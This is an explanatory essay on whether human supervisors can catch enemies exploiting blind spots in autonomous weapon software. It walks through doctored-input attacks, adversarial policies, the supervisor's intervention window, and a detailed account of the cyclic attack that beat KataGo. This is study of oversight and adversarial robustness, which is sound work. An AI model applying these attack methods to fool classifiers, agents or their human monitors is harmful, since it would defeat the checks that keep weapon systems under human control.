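# Can human supervisors protect autonomous weapons from being exploited?

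## What is an exploitable blind spot, and where does a human supervisor sit?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. A combat agent is the software that decides what a fully or partly autonomous weapon does in a fight. A good agent can outshoot a human gunner in ordinary conditions and still fail badly in an unusual situation that an enemy has learnt to set up. People who study these weapons disagree about whether a human supervisor can do much about such failures.

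Supporters of human supervision want a person placed where they can catch a failure. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, called the requirement that a person authorise each engagement a natural fail-safe, since that person can stop the weapon before it does more damage. Critics answer that the person will be too slow or will fail to notice the problem. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the complaint about speed from a Washington hearing in September 2026. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has some sympathy with that complaint. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described missile defence as a narrow domain where people already cannot be in the loop, and one that he expected to grow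 over several decades.

### The terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon above follows the US Department of Defense's wording, which appears in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. The key word is "selects", because people write the criteria in advance but no person picks the particular truck or drone that the weapon hits. Other governments have not settled on a common definition. Negotiators in Geneva only recently agreed on how to characterise such weapons, after a decade of work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. In that article, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn prefer to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. Supervision is a problem at every degree of autonomy. A gun that finds and tracks drones by itself but then waits for a soldier's approval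 is not an autonomous weapon, yet it has a combat agent that an enemy can study.

A blind spot is a kind of situation that an otherwise capable agent systematically misjudges, meaning that it tends to make the same mistake whenever the situation recurs. An exploit is a repeatable way for an opponent to create that situation and benefit from it. For example, a gun's camera might lose small drones against a low sun. This blind spot may do no harm for years, but once an enemy notices it and sends every attack from the direction of the sunrise, the enemy has an exploit. The exploit will probably work on more than one gun because, as Scharre points out, identical systems share their software flaws. A military therefore has to consider the damage from all the copies in service at once.

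An override is a human action that halts or replaces what the agent was about to do. It is a false override if the agent was acting correctly. False overrides matter because a strong agent's correct actions sometimes look wrong to a person. A supervisor who overrode every surprising action would catch the surprising exploits but lose much of the benefit of using the agent.

Whether a person can improve a strong agent's average performance is a different question from whether they can veto its rare gross failures. A gunner who would shoot worse than the agent in ninety-nine attacks out of a hundred may still be worth having, provided they can recognise the one attack the agent would get badly wrong and don't intervene in the others.

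### Malfunctions, hacks, doctored inputs and adversarial policies

A weapon can misbehave with no enemy involved. Scharre recounts that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. No test had revealed the problem. This was an ordinary malfunction, and when a failure is this drastic, the crew knows something is wrong.

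In a hack, an intruder alters the software or takes over the controls. In 2015 two hackers revealed that they could remotely operate the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. A hacked weapon may no longer be running the agent its owners tested. Much of the defence against hacking is computer security.

In a doctored-input attack, the opponent leaves the software intact and corrupts what reaches it. In the best-known demonstration, MIT researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that led an image classifier to label it a rifle. Scharre describes a similar experiment in which classifiers reported animals and everyday objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that look to people like static or wavy lines. A supervisor could easily catch the turtle error by looking at the toy, but could not catch it if the screen showed only the word "rifle".

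An adversarial policy is a way of acting that beats an agent by triggering its blind spots rather than through general skill. Researchers usually find one by training a second program against a fixed copy of the agent, as they did to beat superhuman Go programs. The agent's software runs as designed and its inputs are accurate. The opponent only makes moves available to it in the environment they share. A drone, for example, can turn, wait or fly slowly. Scharre calls the military version behavioural hacking, in which an enemy uses a system's predictable behaviour to trick it.

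Doctored inputs and adversarial policies overlap in practice, since a plywood tank is both a false picture and an ordinary thing to leave in a field. The distinction still matters because the supervisor's job differs in each case. A doctored input produces a wrong label, which a person with a camera can check. An adversarial policy can make the agent choose the wrong action even when every label is right. The supervisor then has to judge the fight itself, and be skilled enough to tell a bad choice from a good but unfamiliar one.

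### One drone attack under three arrangements

In an invented case, a gun on a truck guards a fuel depot, and its agent ranks incoming drones by how fast they are approaching. The enemy has worked this out. It sends two unarmed quadcopters that repeatedly sprint towards the depot and turn away, while a third drone, carrying explosives, flies in slowly along a line of trees. The gun's sensors detect all three and identify them correctly.

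With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before each engagement. The agent draws a box around one of the sprinting drones and requests permission to fire. The operator sees a real enemy drone, correctly labelled and approaching fast, and approves. The drone turns away, and the agent next requests permission to fire at its partner. A careful operator would not obviously refuse any single request. If the operator does nothing, the gun doesn't fire, so it hits nobody by mistake, but the third drone reaches the fuel.

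When the human is on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The gun fires at every sprint without waiting for approval. The person sees a map with three tracks, the direction of the barrel and a falling ammunition count. Because they have no approvals to give, they may be better placed to notice that the barrel never turns towards the slow track. If they do nothing, the gun keeps shooting at the decoys until the third drone arrives or the ammunition runs out.

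When the human is out of the loop, the crew has switched the gun on but has no working link to it. They can neither see the attack nor intervene while it is happening. They learn what happened from the smoke, and can at most change the settings before the next attack.

The example makes approval look weaker than it often is, because the harm comes from a shot the gun never takes. If the enemy had instead tricked the agent into aiming at a friendly drone on its way home, an operator in the loop could have saved the drone by doing nothing, whereas an operator on the loop would have had to step in. Requiring approval lets a person block the shots the agent proposes, but it doesn't help when the agent fails to propose one. To save the depot, the operator must aim the gun at the slow drone themselves, and the controls must allow it.

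Scharre warns that a person in or on the loop may not notice a failure until it has happened, so supervision can often only limit the damage, not prevent the first mistake. Approval is meaningful only if the operator has enough information to make a real decision. A nominal ability to take over can also be worthless at speed. In his example, handing the wheel of a self-driving car to an inattentive driver in dense highway traffic provides only "the illusion of control". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes while operating. The type of weapon therefore does not determine where the supervisor sits at any given time.

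### The supervisor's task in four steps

Scharre traces the delay between a failure and its correction to slow communications and to the time a person needs to understand the problem and choose a remedy. For an exploit, the task divides into four steps:

1. See the evidence. The slow drone has to appear on a display that the supervisor is looking at.
2. Recognise it as exploitation. The supervisor has to grasp that the sprints are bait and that the agent keeps taking it.
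3. Decide. Someone has to judge that stepping in is better than trusting an agent that is usually right, and has to have the authority to do so.
4. Have the override take effect in time. The order must reach the gun, and the gun must turn and hit.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which Scharre discusses as a case of opaque automation, is an example. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disengaged, the pilots had correctly identified that they had lost their airspeed readings, and the aircraft was flying normally. They then misread its behaviour until it stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

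The steps must also all fit within the intervention window, which is the time between the first sign of an exploit that a person could see and the point after which the harm cannot be undone. Suppose the slow drone needs sixty seconds to reach the fuel and the pattern first becomes visible after twenty. The window is then forty seconds. If the gun takes ten seconds to turn and hit the drone, the supervisor has thirty seconds to notice, understand and decide.

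The chances of success multiply in much the same way. If a supervisor manages each of the four steps eight times in ten, given that the earlier steps went well, all four go well about four times in ten (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). Making one step perfect, such as with a better display, raises the figure only to about 0.51. A supervisor can improve the odds at the third step by stepping in on weaker evidence, but this leads to more false overrides.

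### What armed forces field in 2026

Weapons that can pick their own targets are decades old. The US Army's Patriot missile system and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System, which defends ships, date from the 1980s. Horowitz and Kahn note that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. Crews switch on the automatic mode when they expect more missiles than people could handle, though Scharre told 80,000 Hours that forces have not used such modes widely in conflicts. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that seeks out radars, is about as old. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and similar targets, in places without civilians and often under human supervision. It also warns that the limits on where forces may use them, and against what targets, are loosening.

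Bullfrog, a newer system, shows how hard the labels are to apply. It is a 300-pound robotic mount that detects and tracks drones and aims a machine gun at them. On 20 July 2026 its maker, Allen Control Systems, announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen it for L-MADIS, an air-defence system on two light vehicles that relies heavily on electronic warfare. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, adds that the Army and Navy already use it. For the Marines it is at the prototype stage.

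Sampson calls Bullfrog an autonomous weapon system, and the JURIST commentary lists it among autonomous weapons already in the field. But according to The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense*, a human operator authorises every engagement, which puts a human in the loop. The mount has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so whether a human must approve each engagement may depend more on how the crew sets it up than on what the machine can do. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* raises a different worry, that the operator makes a single decision, possibly under pressure, based largely on what the software reports.

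Software that recommends targets to commanders, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, belongs to a separate category. Horowitz and Kahn classify it as decision support, because people decide whether to proceed and then pass the targets to whoever operates the weapons.

Drones are widely used in Ukraine, but full autonomy is rare. AI handles particular functions, such as recognising a target, tracking it or flying the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of 2026, but The Decoder cautions against reading "unmanned" as "autonomous". In a robot operation near Lyptsi in December 2024, for example, people steered the machines by remote control.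 Russia's Lancet munition may be an exception. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that it is widely deployed and reportedly has autonomous targeting.

*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a test that reportedly took place with no human in or on the loop. Around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones are said to have cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck without human input. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a drone company and so has an interest in the story. Kyiv has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine fields no such system. *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (InternetUA, 2026) adds that human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, from which the developers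 concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. It is unclear how well the autonomous drones chose their targets compared with human pilots.

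## Why might a human supervisor limit the harm when an agent is exploited?

A supervisor who misses an agent's first mistake may still prevent later ones. Scharre therefore considers both how often a weapon fails and how much it can destroy before someone corrects it.

### Damage before correction

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the amount of destruction it could cause before someone corrects a failure. This depends partly on the task, since a heavy bomber that picks the wrong target does more harm than a small drone with a pistol. It also grows with the time until the correction, the speed at which the weapon engages targets, the ammunition it carries and the area it can reach. These factors apply to both software bugs and exploits, but an enemy with an exploit can wait until a failure would do the most harm.

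Scharre compares four weapons that home in on radars, and supposes that the same flaw makes them all mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy targets. The HARM missile, which a crew launches at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can detect little beyond its intended target. If one goes astray, the crew can stop launching them. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each Harpy can hit only one wrong target, but the crew may be unable to recall those already in the air. The other two weapons are hypothetical drones carrying several missiles. One needs a person to approve each target, so the operator can stop it after the first error. The other attacks without approval and can continue until its missiles run out.

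Suppose an exploit makes a gun with 12 rounds fire one at a wrong target every 20 seconds. Without a supervisor, the gun makes 12 wrong engagements and runs out of ammunition after four minutes. A supervisor who needs 60 seconds to stop it limits the harm to about three wrong engagements, which prevents about three quarters of the damage.

How much harm supervision prevents depends on the weapon's pace as much as on the supervisor's. If the gun engages a target every five seconds, it uses up all 12 rounds within the minute that the supervisor needs to intervene, so supervision prevents nothing. A bigger magazine increases the benefit of supervision. With 60 rounds, the slower gun would make 60 wrong engagements unsupervised but still only about three under supervision.

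With a human in the loop, the operator's decisions limit the harm, rather than the time that passes. The gun cannot fire again without approval, so the harm equals the number of bad requests the operator approves before noticing the exploit. That number may be one or zero, but an operator who never notices will approve all 12.

The calculation counts only wrong shots, so it leaves out failures to fire, such as the one at the fuel depot.

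### One flaw in a hundred weapons

If 100 of these guns share the flaw and the enemy exploits them all, there would be about 300 wrong engagements with supervisors and 1,200 without. Scharre worries most about failures on this scale, which could cause mass fratricide, the killing of large numbers of one's own troops. People vary more than copies of one program, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make exactly the same mistake across a battlefront.

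A weapon that rarely fails in testing can still fail many times in a war, because it has so many chances to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US and its allies had 60 Patriot batteries in the field and flew 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the possible encounters between batteries and friendly aircraft in the millions. Scharre points out that even with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter, the deaths from friendly fire could number in the hundreds. The tested rate is even less informative when an enemy exploits the weapon, because the enemy sets up the rare situation on purpose.

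The figure of 300 assumes every supervisor succeeds. If only 41 of the 100 succeed, roughly the rate in the earlier four-step example, the total is 831 (41 × 3 + 59 × 12), and supervision prevents less than a third of the damage.

Variety among supervisors might help more than that average suggests, because the first to notice can warn the rest. If the enemy strikes ten guns first and a warning leads the other crews to switch theirs off, the total could be as low as 30. But a warning can't help if the enemy strikes all 100 guns at once, and switching off the other 90 puts them out of action, which may suit the enemy. Supervisors are also less varied than people in general, and crews who have all learnt to trust the system may all trust it at the wrong moment.

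### Circuit breakers and firewalls

Scharre's best-known image of the supervisor comes from finance. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American shares, lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes, and automated trading programs at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices drop too fast. In *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, an April 2015 opinion piece in Defense One, Scharre proposed two human equivalents for weapons: "human circuit breakers" to halt a system that begins to fail, and "human firewalls" to protect it against hacking and spoofing (feeding it false data).

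His 2016 report explains the circuit breaker with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. Having a person approve each shot loosens the coupling by giving that person a chance to react.

Scharre's example is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks off the sky around them as a no-fire zone, which it can do more precisely than a person. The operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. Scharre calls this division of labour "centaur warfighting", after the mixed teams of people and computers in chess. The machine aims, and the person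 judges whether force is appropriate and acts as a fail-safe.

Scharre's main wartime evidence that a human can act as a fail-safe comes from two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 despite having people in the loop. Scharre argues that the crews quickly regained control and that a Patriot nobody could stop might have shot down far more aircraft. That is plausible, because the day after the Tornado was lost, another battery locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar.

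Still, the Patriot evidence is weaker than it looks. The two shootdowns were nine days apart, and in between the batteries stayed on standby to prevent automatic firing. This was an institution reacting over days rather than a single supervisor stopping a gun within a minute, and it didn't save the F/A-18. There was also no enemy trying to keep the failures going.

Scharre's 2016 report gives the reasoning behind a human firewall, though it doesn't use the phrase and his opinion piece doesn't explain how one would work. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a ruse, and one who receives target coordinates that match their own base will assume a mistake. A machine has no such common sense. So a firewall blocks an attack before it does any damage, whereas a circuit breaker limits the damage after a failure begins.

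This kind of firewall works better against absurd instructions than against adversarial policies. A gun that fires at the faster of two enemy drones isn't doing anything absurd, even if the enemy wants it to pick that drone. The firewall also has to be out of the attacker's reach. Scharre notes that crews on ships and bases can physically disable a weapon beside them, but a remote supervisor depends on software, so a single hack might both misdirect the weapon and lock the supervisor out.

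### Fooling the person as well as the machine

Supporters of oversight also argue that a person and a neural network rarely fail on the same input, so an enemy has to fool both. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) named their paper, *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, after experiments in which slight changes to photographs of school buses led a network to label them as ostriches. They write that no human operator would make that mistake, so they want to keep people as a fail-safe.

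A second machine may not offer the same protection as a human supervisor. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes an altered photograph of a Georgetown University building that looked unchanged to people, but that an image-recognition program labelled a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Lohn warns that such a technique can fool many different programs at once, even if the attacker doesn't know which ones the victim uses. But a person can still catch the error by comparing the label with the picture, as with the toy turtle.

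Multiplying the network's error rate by the human supervisor's overstates how much the supervisor protects against exploits. Suppose a network misjudges one input in 100 and a person misjudges one in 20. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about one input in 2,000. But an enemy with a reliable exploit makes the network fail every time, so the combined failure rate is the rate at which the person misses that exploit. Even one in 20 may be too low, because the enemy can try many exploits and keep the ones that people tend to miss.

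So even if people and networks make different mistakes on average, the argument holds only if situations that fool both are rare, or at least hard for an enemy to find. The supervisor must also have evidence the attack has not corrupted, and must actually look at it.

A fatal car crash shows how the assumption of independence can fail between machines. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, discusses the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Two of the three failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote among them would have failed too. A person differs from a camera system much more than one sensor system differs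 from another, but darkness, smoke or clutter can hinder both the person and the camera.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an invented scenario in which it would hardly matter that people see differently from AI. The US military uses AI to search aerial images, radar images and intercepted signals for a valuable enemy asset, and people check only what the AI reports finding. If the enemy hides the asset from the AI, the reviewers receive nothing to check.

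### Danks's recommendation and its limit

*How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) considers both the value of human supervisors and the conditions under which they fail. IEEE Spectrum published this CNAS essay by the philosopher David Danks, then at Carnegie Mellon University. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is the Washington think tank that published Scharre's report.

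Danks first argues that attacks on military AI are likely because a military's enemies have the time and motive to work out exactly where to put tape on a stop sign or which pixels to change. In everyday life, one might hope that the effort required would prevent such attacks. Armed forces also most want to send machines where soldiers would be in the most danger, which tends to be where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. The conditions that trigger a failure are also unintuitive to people, so it is hard to predict when an attack will come or how the machine will respond.

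Danks proposes keeping people in or on the loop because attacks aimed at machines usually don't affect people. For example, a driver finds tape on a stop sign annoying but still stops. He expects that a person working with an AI can "(hopefully!)" recognise the attack and guide the system back to sensible behaviour, but he cites no experiment in which supervisors did this. His evidence is that people see through the trick when they look at the same object as the machine, which doesn't establish that a busy operator will notice the machine's mistake.

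The remedy works only where a person can be directly involved, and Danks thinks this often won't be possible in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Armed forces collect far more data than people can examine, so commanders increasingly act on a picture of the world built by AI. His extreme example is nuclear weapons. Even if a government reserves the launch decision for people, it may give them information that AI has filtered. An attacker could then distort what those people believe without tampering with the decision-making machinery.

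Danks considers requiring the AI to show its evidence, and finds three difficulties:

- Permitting only AI systems that can explain themselves narrows the choice of models and arguably limits performance.
- Some sensors now do part of the analysis themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when a person wants to check it.
- Even if the evidence is available, there may be no time to look at it.

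Amoroso and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the explanation too. In one experiment they describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The program still identified the truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it. A supervisor who relied on such explanations could distrust a correct answer or trust a wrong one.

Two military cases that Scharre recounts show what independent evidence might look like. In April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar, using an infrared sensor in the bomb's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Their live view of the target let the crew see that it didn't match what they had been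 told to expect.

A supervisor's background knowledge can stand in for a second sensor. On 26 September 1983, an automated warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty, had no second sensor to check this against, but he judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles and reported a malfunction. He was right, as the system's satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Background knowledge helps less against deliberate deception, because an enemy who knew how Petrov would reason could have tried to fake a much larger attack.

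### Would supervision make exploits less worth finding?

Supervision might also discourage enemies from looking for exploits. In the example of the 100 guns, a successful exploit causes 1,200 wrong engagements without supervisors and 300 with them. If the enemy will make the effort to find and prepare an exploit only when it expects more than 500 wrong engagements, it will look for one only when the guns are unsupervised. Supervisors might also spot the exploit early, leaving the enemy less time to use it before the guns' owners respond.

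The argument that supervision would deter attackers by limiting the damage is an inference. Scharre comes close to making it when he writes that adversaries would have strong incentives to hack weapons that could keep attacking friendly forces until their ammunition ran out. If the scale of the damage creates the incentive, reducing the damage ought to weaken it. Lohn recommends human oversight as one of several ways to make a system more resilient, but says that defences in general raise attackers' costs only in some narrow cases. Neither Scharre, Lohn, nor Zhang and colleagues measured how attackers respond to supervision.

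A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues provides some evidence of how much effort an attack takes. They attacked an image-recognition network that was normally right 73% of the time. An attacker with complete knowledge of the network cut its accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither its design nor its training data had to build a substitute to practise on, but still cut accuracy to 18%. Secrecy therefore made the attack more laborious but did not prevent it from working. Such attacks are harder to carry out in the field, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy who wants to hide something often has cheaper and more practical methods.

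Their study also supports the idea that early detection matters. They cite the radio and radar contest of the Second World War, in which each side needed to recognise quickly when the other had defeated one of its devices, withdraw that device and field a replacement. For AI, they estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time needed to notice the attack varies widely, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts, and an attentive supervisor could shorten it.

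How much the enemy loses when this happens is less certain. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against a specific known attack is often trivial, whereas Lohn says that weaknesses in machine learning often can't be patched as ordinary software can. Both can be true, because a fix can block one attack but leave the underlying weakness open to a variation. An enemy that loses one exploit may therefore soon have another.

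Supervision could also change which exploits enemies look for. An exploit that makes a gun fire at its own side is easy to notice, so supervision makes it less useful. Enemies would then have more reason to look for exploits that are easier to miss, such as making the gun ignore a slow drone or waste its ammunition on decoys. An enemy might also save its best exploit for a single decisive attack, and fixing the flaw a week later would then do little to help the victim.

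## Could a person watching have caught the exploits that beat Go programs?

Danks expected people to recognise attacks that fool a machine, but he cited no experiment in which a supervisor did so. Researchers have come closer to such an experiment with the board game Go, by training programs to exploit blind spots in software that normally plays better than any person. They published many of the games, so readers can check when the danger became visible and when it became too late to escape.

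Go also makes two of the supervisor's four steps almost trivial. The supervisor can always see the evidence because the whole board is in view, and an override takes effect as soon as someone plays a different move. If a supervisor fails, it will be at recognising the exploit or deciding to overrule a stronger player.

### Capturing stones

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones stay in place unless the opponent captures them. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points touching a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A lone stone away from the edge has four liberties, so the opponent needs four stones to capture it. A large group may have a dozen or more liberties, which gives its owner time to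 respond.

A surrounded group can still avoid capture. If it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, the opponent can't fill both, so the group is permanently safe. A group can also survive by breaking out or by capturing some of the stones around it. Players call a group dead if it can't survive, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who holds more of the 361 points wins, counting both their stones and the empty points they surround. Capturing a large group of stones late can therefore turn a heavy defeat into an easy win.

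### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. A search procedure uses the network to explore what might follow each move, and each position it examines counts as one visit. Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. The researchers estimate that with more than about 128 visits per move, it plays better than any human.

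KataGo became this strong by playing tens of millions of games against itself. The adversary instead played against a copy of KataGo whose network no longer changed, and learnt only from its own moves. It started with a random network and faced weak early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it to a stronger version, and later they raised KataGo's visits in steps to 131,072. To plan ahead, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required being able to run KataGo, but not access to its numerical weights. An enemy who had captured or bought a working copy of a weapon's software would be in a similar position.

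The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total. It used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, because games against a high-visit opponent take a lot of computation. Using 600 visits per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

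Yet the adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games recorded in *Human games*, a page on the project's website. In a month on a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned roughly a novice's rank. KataGo, which beats professionals, loses to an adversary that a novice can beat. KataGo's developer, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

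### A cyclic attack, move by move

The adversary's main exploit, the cyclic attack, targets a group of stones connected in a ring. KataGo rates large rings as much safer than they are. Wu hypothesises that information passes through the network from stone to stone and that the network can't detect when this information has gone all the way round, so it may count the same liberties several times. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring and altered the score by at most one point, but dramatically changed the evaluation from many versions of KataGo.

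Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learnt the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. One of his opponents was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest program then available on the server where they played. Pelrine had the black stones, and the game went as follows:

1. By move 41 he had laid out the frame for the ring. In this attack, the attacker builds a small group as bait, and the program surrounds it with a ring of its own stones.
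2. By move 133 he had loosely encircled the ring from outside, so that White's stones had enemies on both sides.
3. By move 189 the ring could no longer escape, although it still had several liberties.
4. By move 237 he had captured the ring, and the program resigned.

The window for intervening depends on what counts as the first visible sign. If it is the completed encirclement at move 133, the window was at most 56 moves. The program made half of them, so a supervisor would have had up to 28 turns to place a saving stone. Someone who recognised the frame at move 41 would have had up to 74 turns. Wang and colleagues give similar move numbers for three more of Pelrine's wins.

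| Program attacked | Encirclement complete | Ring lost by | Program's turns in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Move 133 | Move 189 | 28 |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 122 | Move 210 | 44 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 156 | Move 199 | About 21 |
| JBXKata005, with a nine-stone head start | Move 141 | Move 227 | 43 |

These are upper limits, because the ring may have been doomed some moves before the one listed. In the last two games, Pelrine had already captured the ring by the listed move.

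The computer adversary can take even longer to close its trap. In a game against KataGo at 1,600 visits, it began building a small group at move 20 that looked dead by normal standards. At move 74 it started using those stones to encircle KataGo's ring. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 189, but played elsewhere. A supervisor would have had 58 turns to intervene from move 74, and one good move on any of the later turns could have been enough.

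That one move can make a large difference to the score, because the adversary gives up much of the board to set its trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website, lists ten sample games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two, by 155.5 and 231.5.

As at the fuel depot, a veto would not be enough, because KataGo never proposes the move that is needed. If a supervisor rejected one move, KataGo might suggest another in the wrong part of the board. The supervisor would have to choose the saving move themselves.

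### KataGo's confidence gives no warning

A supervisor who waited for KataGo's estimate of its own chances to fall would often have had little time to step in. In the games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

Wang and colleagues studied 25 of KataGo's defeats at 1,600 visits and 25 at ten million. In each game, they found the last move at which KataGo could still have won, then counted the moves from there to the capture, assuming the adversary took the quickest route. The average was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at ten million. An alarm that went off one move before the capture would therefore come five to seven moves too late on average.

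A supervisor who checked the estimate against the board might also find it reasonable. In the game that turned at move 189, KataGo put its chances of winning above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in the same position would also have had a large advantage. The position remained winning for any player who would defend the ring, but KataGo's estimate was wrong because KataGo would not defend it.

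In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss, as it did during a fight between moves 248 and 272 of a randomly selected game. These swings could serve as a warning, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often they start while the ring can still be saved.

Giving KataGo more time to search helps only up to a point. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. But the adversary had learnt to set deeper traps for stronger opponents. In five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

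A different Go program would not be a reliable supervisor either. The adversary beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, in 6.1% and 3.5% of games without training against them. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. Pelrine did better by hand, winning six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The argument that people and machines fail on different inputs holds up well here, since several programs share a weakness that people don't seem to have.

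### Evidence that people can see the trap

"As a human, it would be quite easy to spot," Pelrine said of the encirclement, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. According to the expert analysis of the game that turned at move 189, the saving moves would have been trivial to find for any human who played at KataGo's usual level, and even someone who had been playing for only a few months might have found them.

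Pelrine's results show that a person can understand the exploit well enough to use it. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Players outside the team have since used cyclic attacks against other top programs, so the pattern can evidently be taught. But Pelrine and these players were attackers who knew the plan from the first move, while a supervisor has to work out from the opponent's moves that there is a plan.

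The exploit also seems to stay recognisable when its details change. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked versions of KataGo that Wu had retrained to resist the original adversary. One new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against a December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Another won 75% against a May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The new rings and the groups inside them differed in size, shape and position. These differences were enough to defeat the retrained programs, but the researchers judge that they barely change how hard the attack is for a person to handle. Someone who knows how to beat one version would almost certainly know how to beat the others.

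The defence is also simple. The group inside the ring usually has few liberties, so the defender can capture it before the opponent captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can make the correct decisions against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time".

That figure comes from their definition of a "human-robust" program rather than from an experiment with human supervisors. They imagine an all-knowing observer who picks the moment when a person takes over. The person then has to find a good move without hindsight. This is strong evidence that people can fix the problem once they know there is one, but it doesn't show whether they would notice it unprompted, because the observer notices it for them.

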